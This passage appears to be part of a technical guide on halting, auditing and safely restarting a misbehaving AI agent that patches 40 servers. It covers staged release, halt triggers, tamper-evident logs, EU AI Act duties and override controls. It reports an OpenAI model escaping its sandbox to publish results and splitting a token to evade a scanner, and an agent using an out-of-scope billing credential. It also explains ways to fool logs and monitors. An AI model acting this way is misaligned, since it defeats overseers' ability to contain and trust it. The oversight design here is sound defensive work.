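Suppose the half-updated server has three saved states: Wednesday evening's backup, a snapshot from 02:05 on Thursday and the disk as it stood at 02:10. The disk contains a mixture of old and new files. The snapshot is complete, but the agent was already running when the server made it, so it could include an account or scheduled job the agent added. Wednesday's backup is the best choice, but it may still contain a settings file with an exposed credential, so the engineer has to apply the repair again after restoring it.

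The agent's saved conversation is a worse starting point than any of these. It could include a plan to look for another credential, which the restarted agent might continue. The company should start the agent with an empty conversation and a fresh list of servers to update.

Some records must never go back to an earlier state. The study kept its count of attempted actions outside the state that it restored, so a rollback couldn't erase the count. The gate's list of used nonces also needs to be kept outside the restored state, because an old backup of the list wouldn't include 7731.

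### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described how it had returned its long-running model to limited internal use after a pause. The model kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then published the results on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, a type of credential. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later, so the scanner never read the whole token.

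Approving actions one by one would be a poor defence against a split token, because each piece can look harmless. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which earlier models had done badly.

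Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures and rated the bad actions that the new monitor missed as low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. That rating seems too lenient, since the command was harmless only because it timed out. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior, so a replay with no bad actions may be partly luck.

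By the time of the July post, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. But it could see only what its monitoring detected, and it had just learned that agents in its separate hacking tests had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict and later adjusted them to interrupt users less often. Starting strict was sensible, but each adjustment gives the model a little more freedom and should need the same kind of approval as a new stage. The company didn't say how many employees had access or what result would justify giving more employees access. Letting the user resume a paused session is convenient when the alarm is false, but the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

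### A schedule for the 40 servers

All the numbers in this schedule are illustrative. They assume one update per server per week.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Shortest observation period | Measure for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirmed actions | Propose commands on 3 servers, with an operator confirming each one that changes anything | 1 week, 3 updates | No proposal outside the task, and transcripts that match the network records |
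| 2. Supervised trial | Install updates on 10 servers while an operator watches | 2 weeks, 20 updates | At most 1 failed update, with its cause known |
| 3. Wider trial | Install updates on all 40 servers with extra monitoring | 2 weeks, 80 updates | At most 2 failed updates with known causes, and a clean audit of all three stages |
| 4. Normal service | Install updates on all 40 servers with ordinary monitoring | No fixed end | None |

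Before each new stage, the officer sends the approvers the results, and three of them have to sign a new token with a wider scope. The agent can't advance without those signatures, even if a week has passed. If the company moves the servers to a new operating system in the third week, it should repeat the tests before the agent advances, because the earlier results came from a different environment.

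The approvers should set the measures before the first stage, before anyone knows which results would be convenient. OpenAI similarly moves new models in stages, from research to internal use and then to outside customers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each move requires a safety review. OpenAI is less specific about restoring internet access during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that access will stay off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't say what those improvements would be.

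Five weeks of good behavior would still be limited evidence, because the first three stages contain only 103 updates. Even if the agent never tried to use a stray credential in those updates, its true rate of doing so could be nearly 3% per update, by the same formula as for the replays. The stages are useful mainly because real servers produce problems that nobody thought to replay, and because a fault in the first week could affect at most three servers.

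### When to halt again

The company should also decide beforehand what would stop the agent during these stages. *ARC-2* separates events that require an immediate stop from weaker signs of trouble, which lead to closer monitoring or narrower permissions. Applied to the 40 servers, again with illustrative numbers, that might give the following triggers:

| Event | Response | Who may restore the agent's access |
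|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a credential that the token doesn't name, including a dummy one | Automatic halt of every copy | Three of five approvers, with a new token |
| The agent tries to connect to the billing database | Automatic halt of every copy | Three of five approvers, with a new token |
| The network records show a connection missing from the transcript | Stop that copy, then halt the rest if nobody can explain it within 2 hours | The approvers after a full halt, otherwise the investigator |
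| Monitoring fails for 5 minutes | Suspend all the agent's credentials | The operator, once monitoring works and someone has checked the gap |
| Failed updates exceed the stage's limit | Return to the previous stage | Three of five approvers |

A single bad reading may be a measurement error, so *ARC-2* would set it aside until a second observation or a check of its source confirms it. Otherwise, every faulty sensor would permanently reduce what the system may do. This makes sense for a slow measure such as the rate of failed updates, but it would be a mistake for the first two triggers, where waiting for confirmation means letting the agent try again.

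Those two triggers are automatic because people take longer to react than computers take to stop. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even with this quick human response, an agent sending one command every five seconds would send 216 in those 18 minutes. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which stops a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, enough time for the same agent to send only seven commands.

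Credentials can limit the damage even if nobody notices a problem. If a credential lasts an hour, the same agent could use it for 720 commands, and a faster agent could use it for more. Tallam cites a proof that limiting the number of uses avoids this, because the cap is the same at any speed. The company could make each credential valid for one hour or 50 commands, whichever comes first, which would be more than enough for one update.

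The operations team should stay ready to install updates by hand until the third stage ends. Otherwise a second halt would stop all updates, and the duty engineer might hesitate to order it. Having people ready to take over matters far more for the agent that dispatches ambulances. *ARC-2* would have that agent's operator decide in advance who is qualified to take over, how quickly they must respond and what happens if nobody does. Human dispatchers would have to remain on shift throughout the staged return, even in weeks when the agent handled every call correctly.

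## The audit trail of halts, attempts and releases

By the time the agent returns to normal service, the approvers will have signed at least four tokens, one for each stage. If the agent misbehaves again six months later, the next investigator will want to know who agreed to each stage, what they had read, and whether anybody tried to start the agent without their approval. She may also have to convince a customer or regulator who doesn't trust the company's account.

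### What to record

| Event | What to record | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Who or what ordered it, the trigger, the time and every copy stopped | Did the halt reach every copy? |
| Preserved state | Hashes of the copies, where they are and who has opened them | Has the evidence changed? |
| Delivery of evidence | The hash of the file each approver received, the time and the screen she saw | Did the approvers judge the same file? |
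| Decision | Approval or refusal, signature and reasons | Why did she decide that way? |
| Failed attempt | The token or lack of one, the account, the machine and the check that failed | Was it a mistake or an attack? |
| Expired token | Its nonce, its signers and any later attempt to use it | Did someone keep a copy? |
| Change to the approver list | The old and new lists, the keys and who agreed | Did someone add a friendly approver? |
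| Emergency override | Who used it, why and what it released | Was there an emergency? |
| Restart | The operator, the software hash, the scope and the servers | Did the approved version start? |
| Later results | Failed updates, the results of each stage and any new halt | Was the release a good decision? |

The log needs a separate entry for the evidence each approver read. If the officer corrects the file after two approvers have read it, the log should show that the third read a different version. Saparning would keep a full list of the evidence behind each decision, with a hash for every item, so that nobody can later add a favorable test result or remove an unfavorable one. The company needs the last row to learn whose doubts were justified, but that row is easy to forget because the incident seems to be over by then.

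Fixed fields also make a log easier to search than prose does. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in simulated logs of an AI agent's actions. A text search for one safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so the difference might be smaller in a real investigation.

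### A sample log

The company's log of the 02:10 halt might look like this, with the hashes and signatures left out.

| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thu 02:10 | Halt command | Duty engineer halts 40 copies; the agent used a billing credential outside its task |
| 2 | Thu 02:16 | Credential store | Head of security cancels the billing credential |
| 3 | Thu 09:40 | Evidence store | Investigator deposits copies of memory and disks |
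| 4 | Fri 22:41 | Gate | Refuses credentials to a copy of the agent on server 17: no token |
| 5 | Sat 10:05 | Incident file | Head of security traces entry 4 to an old recovery script, disables it and finds no changed files |
| 6 | Sat 11:00 | Evidence store | Five approvers receive the file, version 1 |
| 7 | Sat 15:20 | Approval program | Billing manager refuses: her database shows two connections, the transcript one |
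| 8 | Tue 08:00 | Evidence store | Five approvers receive the file, version 2 |
| 9 | Tue 10:20 | Approval program | Head of operations approves token 7731 |
| 10 | Tue 11:05 | Approval program | Billing manager approves token 7731 |
| 11 | Tue 14:40 | Approval program | Outside reviewer approves token 7731 |
| 12 | Tue 14:50 | Gate | Accepts token 7731 |
| 13 | Tue 14:52 | Gate | Operator starts the agent |

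The attempt in entry 4 may have done harm even though the gate refused it. A copy of the agent had to be running before it could request credentials, and it could have changed files on server 17 in that time. The head of security therefore compares the server's disk with Thursday's copy as well as disabling the script.

### Who reviews failed attempts

Whoever reviews a restart attempt shouldn't belong to the team that wants the agent back, since that team may have made the attempt. The head of security is a reasonable choice, but attempts from the security department should go to an outside reviewer. The evidence file should also list every failed attempt, so that approvers considering a later request know about the earlier failures.

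How quickly someone needs to investigate a refusal depends on which check failed. Fernandez's verifier gives a separate code for each kind of refusal, including an invalid signature, a revoked key and a repeated submission. A token signed with a revoked key may mean that someone is using a stolen key, and should trigger an immediate alert, even at night. A changed software hash probably means that an engineer edited a file, and can wait until morning.

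Failed attempts are most informative when they are logged alongside successful ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, records every login result and every decision in one ordered log. A reviewer can then see that nine failed logins came just before a successful one.

Too many entries can also hide an important one. If the recovery script had retried every five minutes until Tuesday's release, it could have produced more than 1,000 identical refusals, and a reviewer could easily miss a single forged signature among them. The review screen should group identical refusals and show the count, while the log keeps every entry.

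### Hash chains

An administrator who would rather nobody knew about the old script could open the log and delete entry 4. A hash chain makes this detectable:

1. The log program writes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it.
2. It hashes the result and stores that hash.
3. The next entry includes the stored hash, and so on.

Suppose three log entries are represented by the numbers 12, 7 and 30. A toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new number and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 0, the three hashes are 12, 43 and 58. If an administrator changes the 7 to an 8, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 12, 44 and 61, and the last two don't match the hashes in the log. To hide the change, the administrator would have to recalculate the hash for that entry and every later one.

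In a hash chain, the newest entry has no later hash to protect it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten places, including the last two entries. The chain exposed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final entry. Sealing the log in batches of 100 caught those too. But the researchers acknowledge that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, detecting the missing entries requires a copy kept elsewhere.

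### The Accountability Proof Block's log test

Fernandez stores the signed decisions in a chain that also uses a secret key. Each link is an HMAC, a kind of hash that only someone with the key can calculate, so an administrator without the key can't recalculate the later links. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways:

- changing the drift estimate in a middle entry;
- deleting the middle entry;
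- swapping the first two entries;
- replacing an HMAC with random characters;
- forging the first entry's HMAC and copying it into the second entry, so that the two still appeared to match.

The program detected all five attacks in all 500 trials, 100 for each attack. But the test left out the two attacks that matter most for a release log: deleting the newest entry, rather than one in the middle, and forging an entry with the key.

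Removing the newest entries is simple. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If somebody removes the last two of ten entries, the remaining eight pass every check. An approver's refusal is easiest to remove while it is still the newest entry.

Someone with the log key can rewrite any entry and recalculate the HMACs to match. The machine that writes the log needs the key, so an attacker who takes over that machine probably gets it. Checking an HMAC requires the same key, so any outside auditor who can verify the log can also forge it. The approvers' signatures would still protect the wording of each decision, but the key holder could delete a refusal.

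Copies held outside the company help detect both attacks. After each entry, the log program sends the entry count and the newest hash to an organisation that the company's administrators don't control. If someone removes the last two entries of the sample log, 11 remain while the outside record shows 13. If the key holder deletes Saturday's refusal and rebuilds the chain, its newest hash no longer matches the outside copy. Fernandez leaves outside publication to later work.

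An outside copy doesn't protect entries written after it was made. The company should send a new copy after every entry, and also once an hour when nothing has happened, so that somebody will notice if an attacker blocks the copies.

Keeping the record takes little time or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 millionths of a second per event. They estimate that publishing 1,000 hashes, covering 100,000 events, on a low-cost public blockchain (a shared record that no single organisation controls) would cost $2.30. They recommend a blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. The company and its outside reviewer can instead agree that she will keep the copies.

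### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain means going through all of it. A regulator who wanted to confirm Saturday's refusal would need the rest of the log as well, including parts that have nothing to do with the inquiry. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry with only a few hashes. For a log of eight entries, it works as follows:

1. Hash each of the eight entries.
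2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four hashes.
3. Do the same again, which gives two.
4. Hash those two together. The result, called the root, depends on every entry.

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 3, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn and compares the final hash with the root. If somebody has changed entry 4, the two won't match.

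Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |

The last row follows because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, just over a million, and each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. Working systems may need larger proofs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events with proofs of 3 KB, although the 27 hashes alone would take only 864 bytes.

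A Merkle tree can also show that nobody has changed the log's older entries. Suppose the outside reviewer holds the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The company sends her one hash covering entries 5 to 7. She combines it with her old root, and the result should equal the new root, but it won't if anyone has altered any of the first four entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

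### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

The web already uses a system built on these trees. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a certificate issued to the wrong person could let an attacker impersonate a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs to which companies submit the certificates they issue. The log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, and browsers can reject a certificate that doesn't have one. A bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, which makes a bad certificate hard to use in secret, although the logs don't prevent one from being issued.

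A release log could follow the same pattern. If the gate refuses any token without proof that the log contains it, nobody can use the gate without leaving a record. Browsers can accept the receipt alone because a web page can't wait while the log produces a full proof, but a restart that follows more than five days of investigation can wait a few seconds for one. The gate has to record unauthorised attempts itself, because nobody will log those in advance.

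Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. The company might show a regulator a log without Saturday's refusal and show the approvers the full one. Each version, examined alone, would pass every check. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the hash chain nor the batches detected any of ten such forked logs, but comparing the logs with an outside copy exposed them all.

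*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of what AI agents do, adopts a published defence in which independent witnesses sign each new root. For the 40 servers, the witnesses might be the outside reviewer, the company's insurer and its accountants:

1. The log program sends each witness the new root, the number of entries and a proof that the new log extends the old one.
2. Each witness checks the proof against the last root she signed.
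3. If the proof is valid, she signs the new root.
4. The gate, and anyone who audits the log, accepts only roots with at least two of the three signatures.

Any two pairs of witnesses have at least one member in common, so the company could get two conflicting versions accepted only if at least one witness signed both. An honest witness wouldn't, because the second version would fail her check. The system also keeps working if one witness is unavailable. The witnesses never see the entries, so the insurer learns nothing about the billing database.

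### What a protected log cannot show

A protected log can contain false records from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the model and records what it does. In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply from the record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote them.

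Careful reading misses many altered records. When researchers altered records in one place, a panel of people spotted 37% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones. The best of three AI models spotted 49% and wrongly suspected 5%. Comparing the harness's record with a second log worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of the messages between harness and model, outside the harness's control, and checked each record against the other. In one set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

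The credential store can keep its own list of the credentials it issues, which gives the company a second record of releases. If that list shows that the agent received credentials at 01:20 on Sunday and the gate has no matching entry, someone got around the gate. Like the scheduler and credential gates, the two records should have different administrators.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes settling beforehand what a claim covers, which records would decide it and who writes them. A company might claim that no copy of the agent received credentials between Thursday's halt and Tuesday's release. One credential issued on Sunday would contradict that. If the credential store lost an hour of its record of issued credentials, the claim would be undecidable, even if the surviving records showed none issued. Companies will be tempted to treat the claim as supported because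 nothing in those records contradicts it.

Like the release token, the log can't show whether the approvers' evidence was true, and it is weak evidence of what an approver was thinking. In the sample, the head of operations received version 2 at 08:00 and signed at 10:20. The log would reveal an approver who signed after four minutes, but it can't show whether one who took two hours spent them reading or in a meeting. An approver's written reasons help, particularly when they are bad. Good reasons prove less, because the approver could have copied them from a colleague or asked an AI model to write them. Zhao accepts that even a complete set of records can't establish what an approver understood.

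### Access, privacy and retention

The approvers, the investigator and the auditors need to read the whole log. Managers waiting for the agent to restart shouldn't see who has signed while a request is open, because they would then know whom to pressure. The agent shouldn't be able to read the log, since the approvers' reasons show what would convince them. The company should also record who reads the log.

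Much of the content is sensitive, so Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the log and store the full content separately, encrypting each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But the program derives those keys from a single batch key, so a court that obtains it can read everything in the batch. The company also needs a backup of the stored content, because if the content is lost, the hashes can prove only that it once existed.

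A hash doesn't hide a short entry. If an entry contains only "approve" or "refuse", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. The program should add random characters to each entry before hashing it and store those characters with the encrypted content.

Privacy law may require the company to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, and records the erasure as a new entry. The chain can therefore still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that making data unreadable may not satisfy the EU's data protection law, depending on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

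Release records should last for as long as the agent or its successor is in use, and for some years afterwards. They are small, so storage is a poor reason to delete them. The memory and disk copies are much larger and full of other people's data, so the company might delete them sooner, once no inquiry needs them. Six months could be too short even for these copies. OpenAI's agents were already using a message board in late May 2026, and lawmakers were still asking about the July attack in a letter dated 29 October. Under a six-month limit, the company would have deleted the May records within about a month of that letter.

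### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Four provisions of the EU AI Act deal with logs or evidence. All of them concern high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
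| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 73(6) | The provider | After reporting a serious incident, investigate it, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause | 2 August 2026 |

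The first three are in the part of the Act that the Digital Omnibus postponed, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Omnibus didn't reword them, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it lets the European Commission limit Article 12 or 19 for some regulated products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

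Article 73 was not postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, provisions that weren't postponed apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 73(6), like the authorities' powers over high-risk systems, may have little effect until the postponed duties begin.

Cuatrecasas describes a grace period that exempts a type of system already on the market from the new duties until its design changes significantly. A repair after a halt could count as such a change, and the repaired system would then have to meet logging rules that didn't apply to the faulty one. It's unclear whether new instructions for an agent would also count.

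Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the company's control. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may never receive the model provider's logs. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that such firms may struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance.

Article 73(6) protects evidence of what caused a serious incident, much as the preservation duty in H.R. 9917 would. A provider that repairs and restarts a system before telling the authorities could break the rule if the repair destroys that evidence. Keeping a complete copy of the halted system makes a breach less likely, but the provider should still notify the authorities before repairing it.

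None of the four provisions requires anyone to record who approved a restart, what they read or who refused. Article 12 concerns events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. A failed start might count as such an event if the system logs it, but an approver's reasons arise outside the system. The nearest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match.

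Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. And the 40-server agent probably isn't high-risk, unless it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The company could therefore comply with the Act without keeping any record of its release decision. Customers who want a record of releases, refusals and failed attempts should ask for it in their contracts.

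## Keeping override and recovery routes from becoming a bypass

The gate keeps the agent off until someone approves a release. It gives less protection against people who misuse a permitted route, and the company needs several routes that can undo the halt without a forged signature. Approvers leave and lose their keys, so somebody must be able to change the list of approvers. Engineers have to run the agent while they repair it. The company may also want an emergency override for releasing the agent when the normal approvers can't act.

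| How the route becomes a bypass | Preventive control | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The override becomes the usual way to restart | Each use locks the override until a review ends | Overrides at times when the approvers were answering messages |
| One administrator replaces the approvers | Three current approvers must sign any change to the list | A release signed by people who joined the list days earlier |
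| A maintenance mode skips the checks | The mode works only on test machines that hold no real credentials, and ends after two hours | Maintenance starts on working servers |
| Repeated alarms teach staff to approve | Engineers repair the causes of false alarms, and each approval needs evidence about that particular halt | Approvals within minutes of receiving the file, with identical reasons |

### One key to resume treatment

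The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. It is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the cases from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could stop in two ways after it detected a fault. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could continue with the same settings by pressing P, for "proceed". The machine allowed this five times before it forced a suspend.

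Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to these messages. Most didn't involve patient safety, and her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

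Her habit was reasonable given what she had seen. Suppose a clinic has 40 pauses a day, 250 days a year, and one of those 10,000 pauses follows an overdose. An operator who always presses P is right 9,999 times, and she cannot tell from the screen which pause is the exception.

In at least three of the accidents, the operator resumed after a pause. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Clinic | What the operator saw | Response | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
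|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A fault message and "no dose" | Tried again four times | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; the overdose would have made a hip replacement necessary |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and a large underdose | Pressed P once | 16,500 to 25,000 | Lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications five months later |
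| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | No dose, then a pause | Pressed P once | 8,000 to 10,000, instead of 86 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

Faults in the machine's software, not the P key, caused the overdoses, at least in Tyler and Yakima. The Tyler patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the operator pressed P and the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. A stricter rule for resuming would have prevented only his second exposure.

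In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing P. AECL instead cut the retry limit from five to three. Fewer retries don't give the operator any more evidence, and the change would have made no difference in Tyler or Yakima, where one press was enough. AECL later proposed to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, and in December 1986 the company agreed that dose faults would suspend treatment.

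Even a full stop helps little if nobody finds the fault. In Hamilton, the machine eventually suspended treatment, but a technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. In Tyler, Leveson and Turner report, the clinic took the machine out of service the day after the accident. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and an independent firm ruled out an electrical problem. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same fault gave another patient a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked together until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly.

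The company with the 40 servers could teach its approvers the same habit by using an oversensitive monitor. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the roughly 2,000 updates the agent installs each year, it causes about 20 false halts. If one update a year is really dangerous, about 95% of halts are false. *ARC-2* recommends pairing such imprecise triggers with responses that cause little disruption. An unusually slow update might therefore stop only one copy of the agent until an engineer has looked at it.

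If the agent halts twice for the same reason, the second release should require new evidence about the cause. The approvers should also see the earlier file, so they know the previous explanation or repair was probably wrong.

### Changing the approver list

An administrator who can edit the list of approvers doesn't need to steal keys to get a restart approved, and can add three accomplices instead. Fernandez suggests requiring several signatures for a decision as important as changing the list. If one signature were enough, a single approver could appoint a majority.

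For the 40 servers, three of the five current approvers should have to sign each change. The gate should then notify all five and wait 48 hours before applying it, so the other two have time to object. New members shouldn't be able to vote on requests opened before they joined.

The company can't wait 48 hours to block a stolen key, so the head of security should be able to suspend any key without anyone else's approval. This power could be abused. If a release required a majority of active approvers, suspending two of the five would cut the number of signatures needed from three to two. The threshold should therefore stay at three however many keys are active. Suspending three keys would still prevent any release, so the other approvers should review each suspension within a day.

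An approver who loses her key can prove her identity to two colleagues in person and create a new key, which three approvers then add to the list. But if three of the five keys are lost, the remaining two approvers can't authorise anything, including replacements. Suppose each key has a 5% chance per year of becoming unusable without its owner noticing. If everyone tests their key once a year, the chance that at least three are unusable by the next test is about 0.1%. After four years without a test, the chance is nearly 5%. Signing a harmless test statement every three months would catch most of these failures early.

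A fire or a faulty software update could still destroy several keys at once, so the company can store recovery keys in sealed envelopes at two other sites. These keys should let the company rebuild the approver list but not release the agent. Anyone who stole them would still have to wait out the 48 hours, and the existing approvers would be notified.

### The safe that would not open

The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names into network addresses. Computers can check that the answers are genuine using a chain of digital signatures that begins with a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and at least three trusted representatives of the internet community meet at one of the sites to sign the keys for a coming quarter.

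On 11 February 2020, the day before one of these ceremonies, a safe at the California site failed to open. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the lock accepted the combination but its bolt didn't move. Staff had to consider whether someone had misdialled it, and they were wary of making things worse because both the lock and the safe had defences against tampering. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, and unusual materials in the safe set off some of those defences. The ceremony was four days late.

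The delay did no damage, partly because the keys were for April to June, which left weeks to spare. ICANN also had a complete replica of the site in Virginia. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), the notice of postponement, said the ceremony might move there, depending on how long the repair took. This was the first time in ten years that ICANN had needed to reschedule a ceremony.

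The company could also keep a spare gate at another site. The spare needs continuously updated copies of the main gate's halt record, approver list and list of used nonces. Otherwise somebody could use token 7731 on the main gate and then again on the spare, starting the agent a second time.

People were harder to replace than equipment. ICANN has seven representatives for each site and needs only three of them, but those who had travelled to California might have had to fly home before the safe was open. Two months later, the pandemic threatened to keep most of them from travelling. Dispersing roles around the world protects against collusion, but Davies calls it "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from that kind of threat. Choosing approvers from different buildings and departments involves the same trade-off. The company should therefore name alternates in advance, each with her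 own key, and check that no manager or building gains a third vote when an alternate steps in.

The ceremony's design already allowed a staff-only version in a disaster, but Davies admits the conditions for using it "had not been well defined". ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), which its board approved a week before the April ceremony, set out four options.

| Option | When ICANN would move to it | Who would decide |
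|---|---|---|
| A. Normal ceremony on 23 April | The starting plan | No new decision needed |
| B. Representatives based in the US only | If the planned ceremony looked doubtful | The president of the ICANN affiliate that manages the key |
| C. Minimum staff in Los Angeles | If option B looked doubtful or couldn't happen by 8 May | ICANN's president |
| D. Stop signing the root zone | If no ceremony could happen by 19 June | ICANN's board |

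Each option weakens the protection more than the one before and needs a more senior decision. Option D would have meant persuading network operators around the world to switch off their signature checks, with a high risk of widespread outages. But if ICANN had done nothing, the checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN therefore needed an exceptional route more than the company with the 40 servers does.

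It used a version of option C. Four representatives sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video, with the right to interrupt. In a mailing-list reply to an earlier outline of the plan, Myasoedov (2020) had warned that using credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the system. The objection is fair because a representative who stays away can normally withhold her credential, and a stand-in could use it against her wishes. ICANN tried to limit the loss of trust by keeping the outside auditor, streaming the ceremony and publishing the recordings. The company does not need such stand-ins because its approvers can sign from anywhere. An alternate who signs with her own key also leaves a clearer record than someone using an absent colleague's.

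In April, ICANN signed nine months of keys instead of three so it wouldn't need another ceremony that year. Pavez (2020) announced that the next ceremony, in February 2021, would follow the same reduced procedure and again cover nine months. An exception used twice in a row could be turning into a routine, although the pandemic was continuing and ICANN's board approved the plan afresh. The company shouldn't copy the advance signing, because a stock of signed tokens would let someone restart the agent after a future halt that the approvers knew nothing about.

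ICANN offers a better model for maintenance. It upgrades locks in separate sessions that never activate the root key, and it audits those sessions to the same standard as the ceremonies. A maintenance mode for the agent could likewise have full logging and no access to real credentials.

### An emergency override for the 40 servers

Davies says that ICANN's security is designed mainly against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it knows that someone has reached it. An override should be just as hard to hide. Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw in the company's server software while the agent is still off. Ten of the 40 servers face the internet and need an update at once, and the company can't reach its approvers. The override might look like this:

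| Feature | Setting | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An attack is under way, and fewer than three approvers or alternates have answered within an hour | Overruling approvers who have refused |
| Keys | Two of three holders must sign: the finance director, an outside board member and a partner at the company's law firm | Opening both routes with the same stolen keys |
| Scope | One named update on ten servers, with an operator watching | Restoring the agent's full access |
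| Expiry | The gate withdraws the agent's credentials after four hours, with no renewal | Turning a temporary release into a permanent one |
| Notice | The gate alerts all five approvers and the log's outside witnesses, and issues credentials only after one witness has acknowledged the alert | Secret use |
| Cancellation | Any approver can end the release alone | Continuing after somebody sees a problem |
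| Review | The outside reviewer reports within three working days, and the override stays locked until then | Routine use |

The override also shouldn't be able to change the approver list, the threshold or the log. Its expiry is stricter than the release token's, which limits only when the agent may start. If the agent restarts before the repair is finished, it will run the version that misbehaved at 02:10, so the network block on the billing database has to be in place first.

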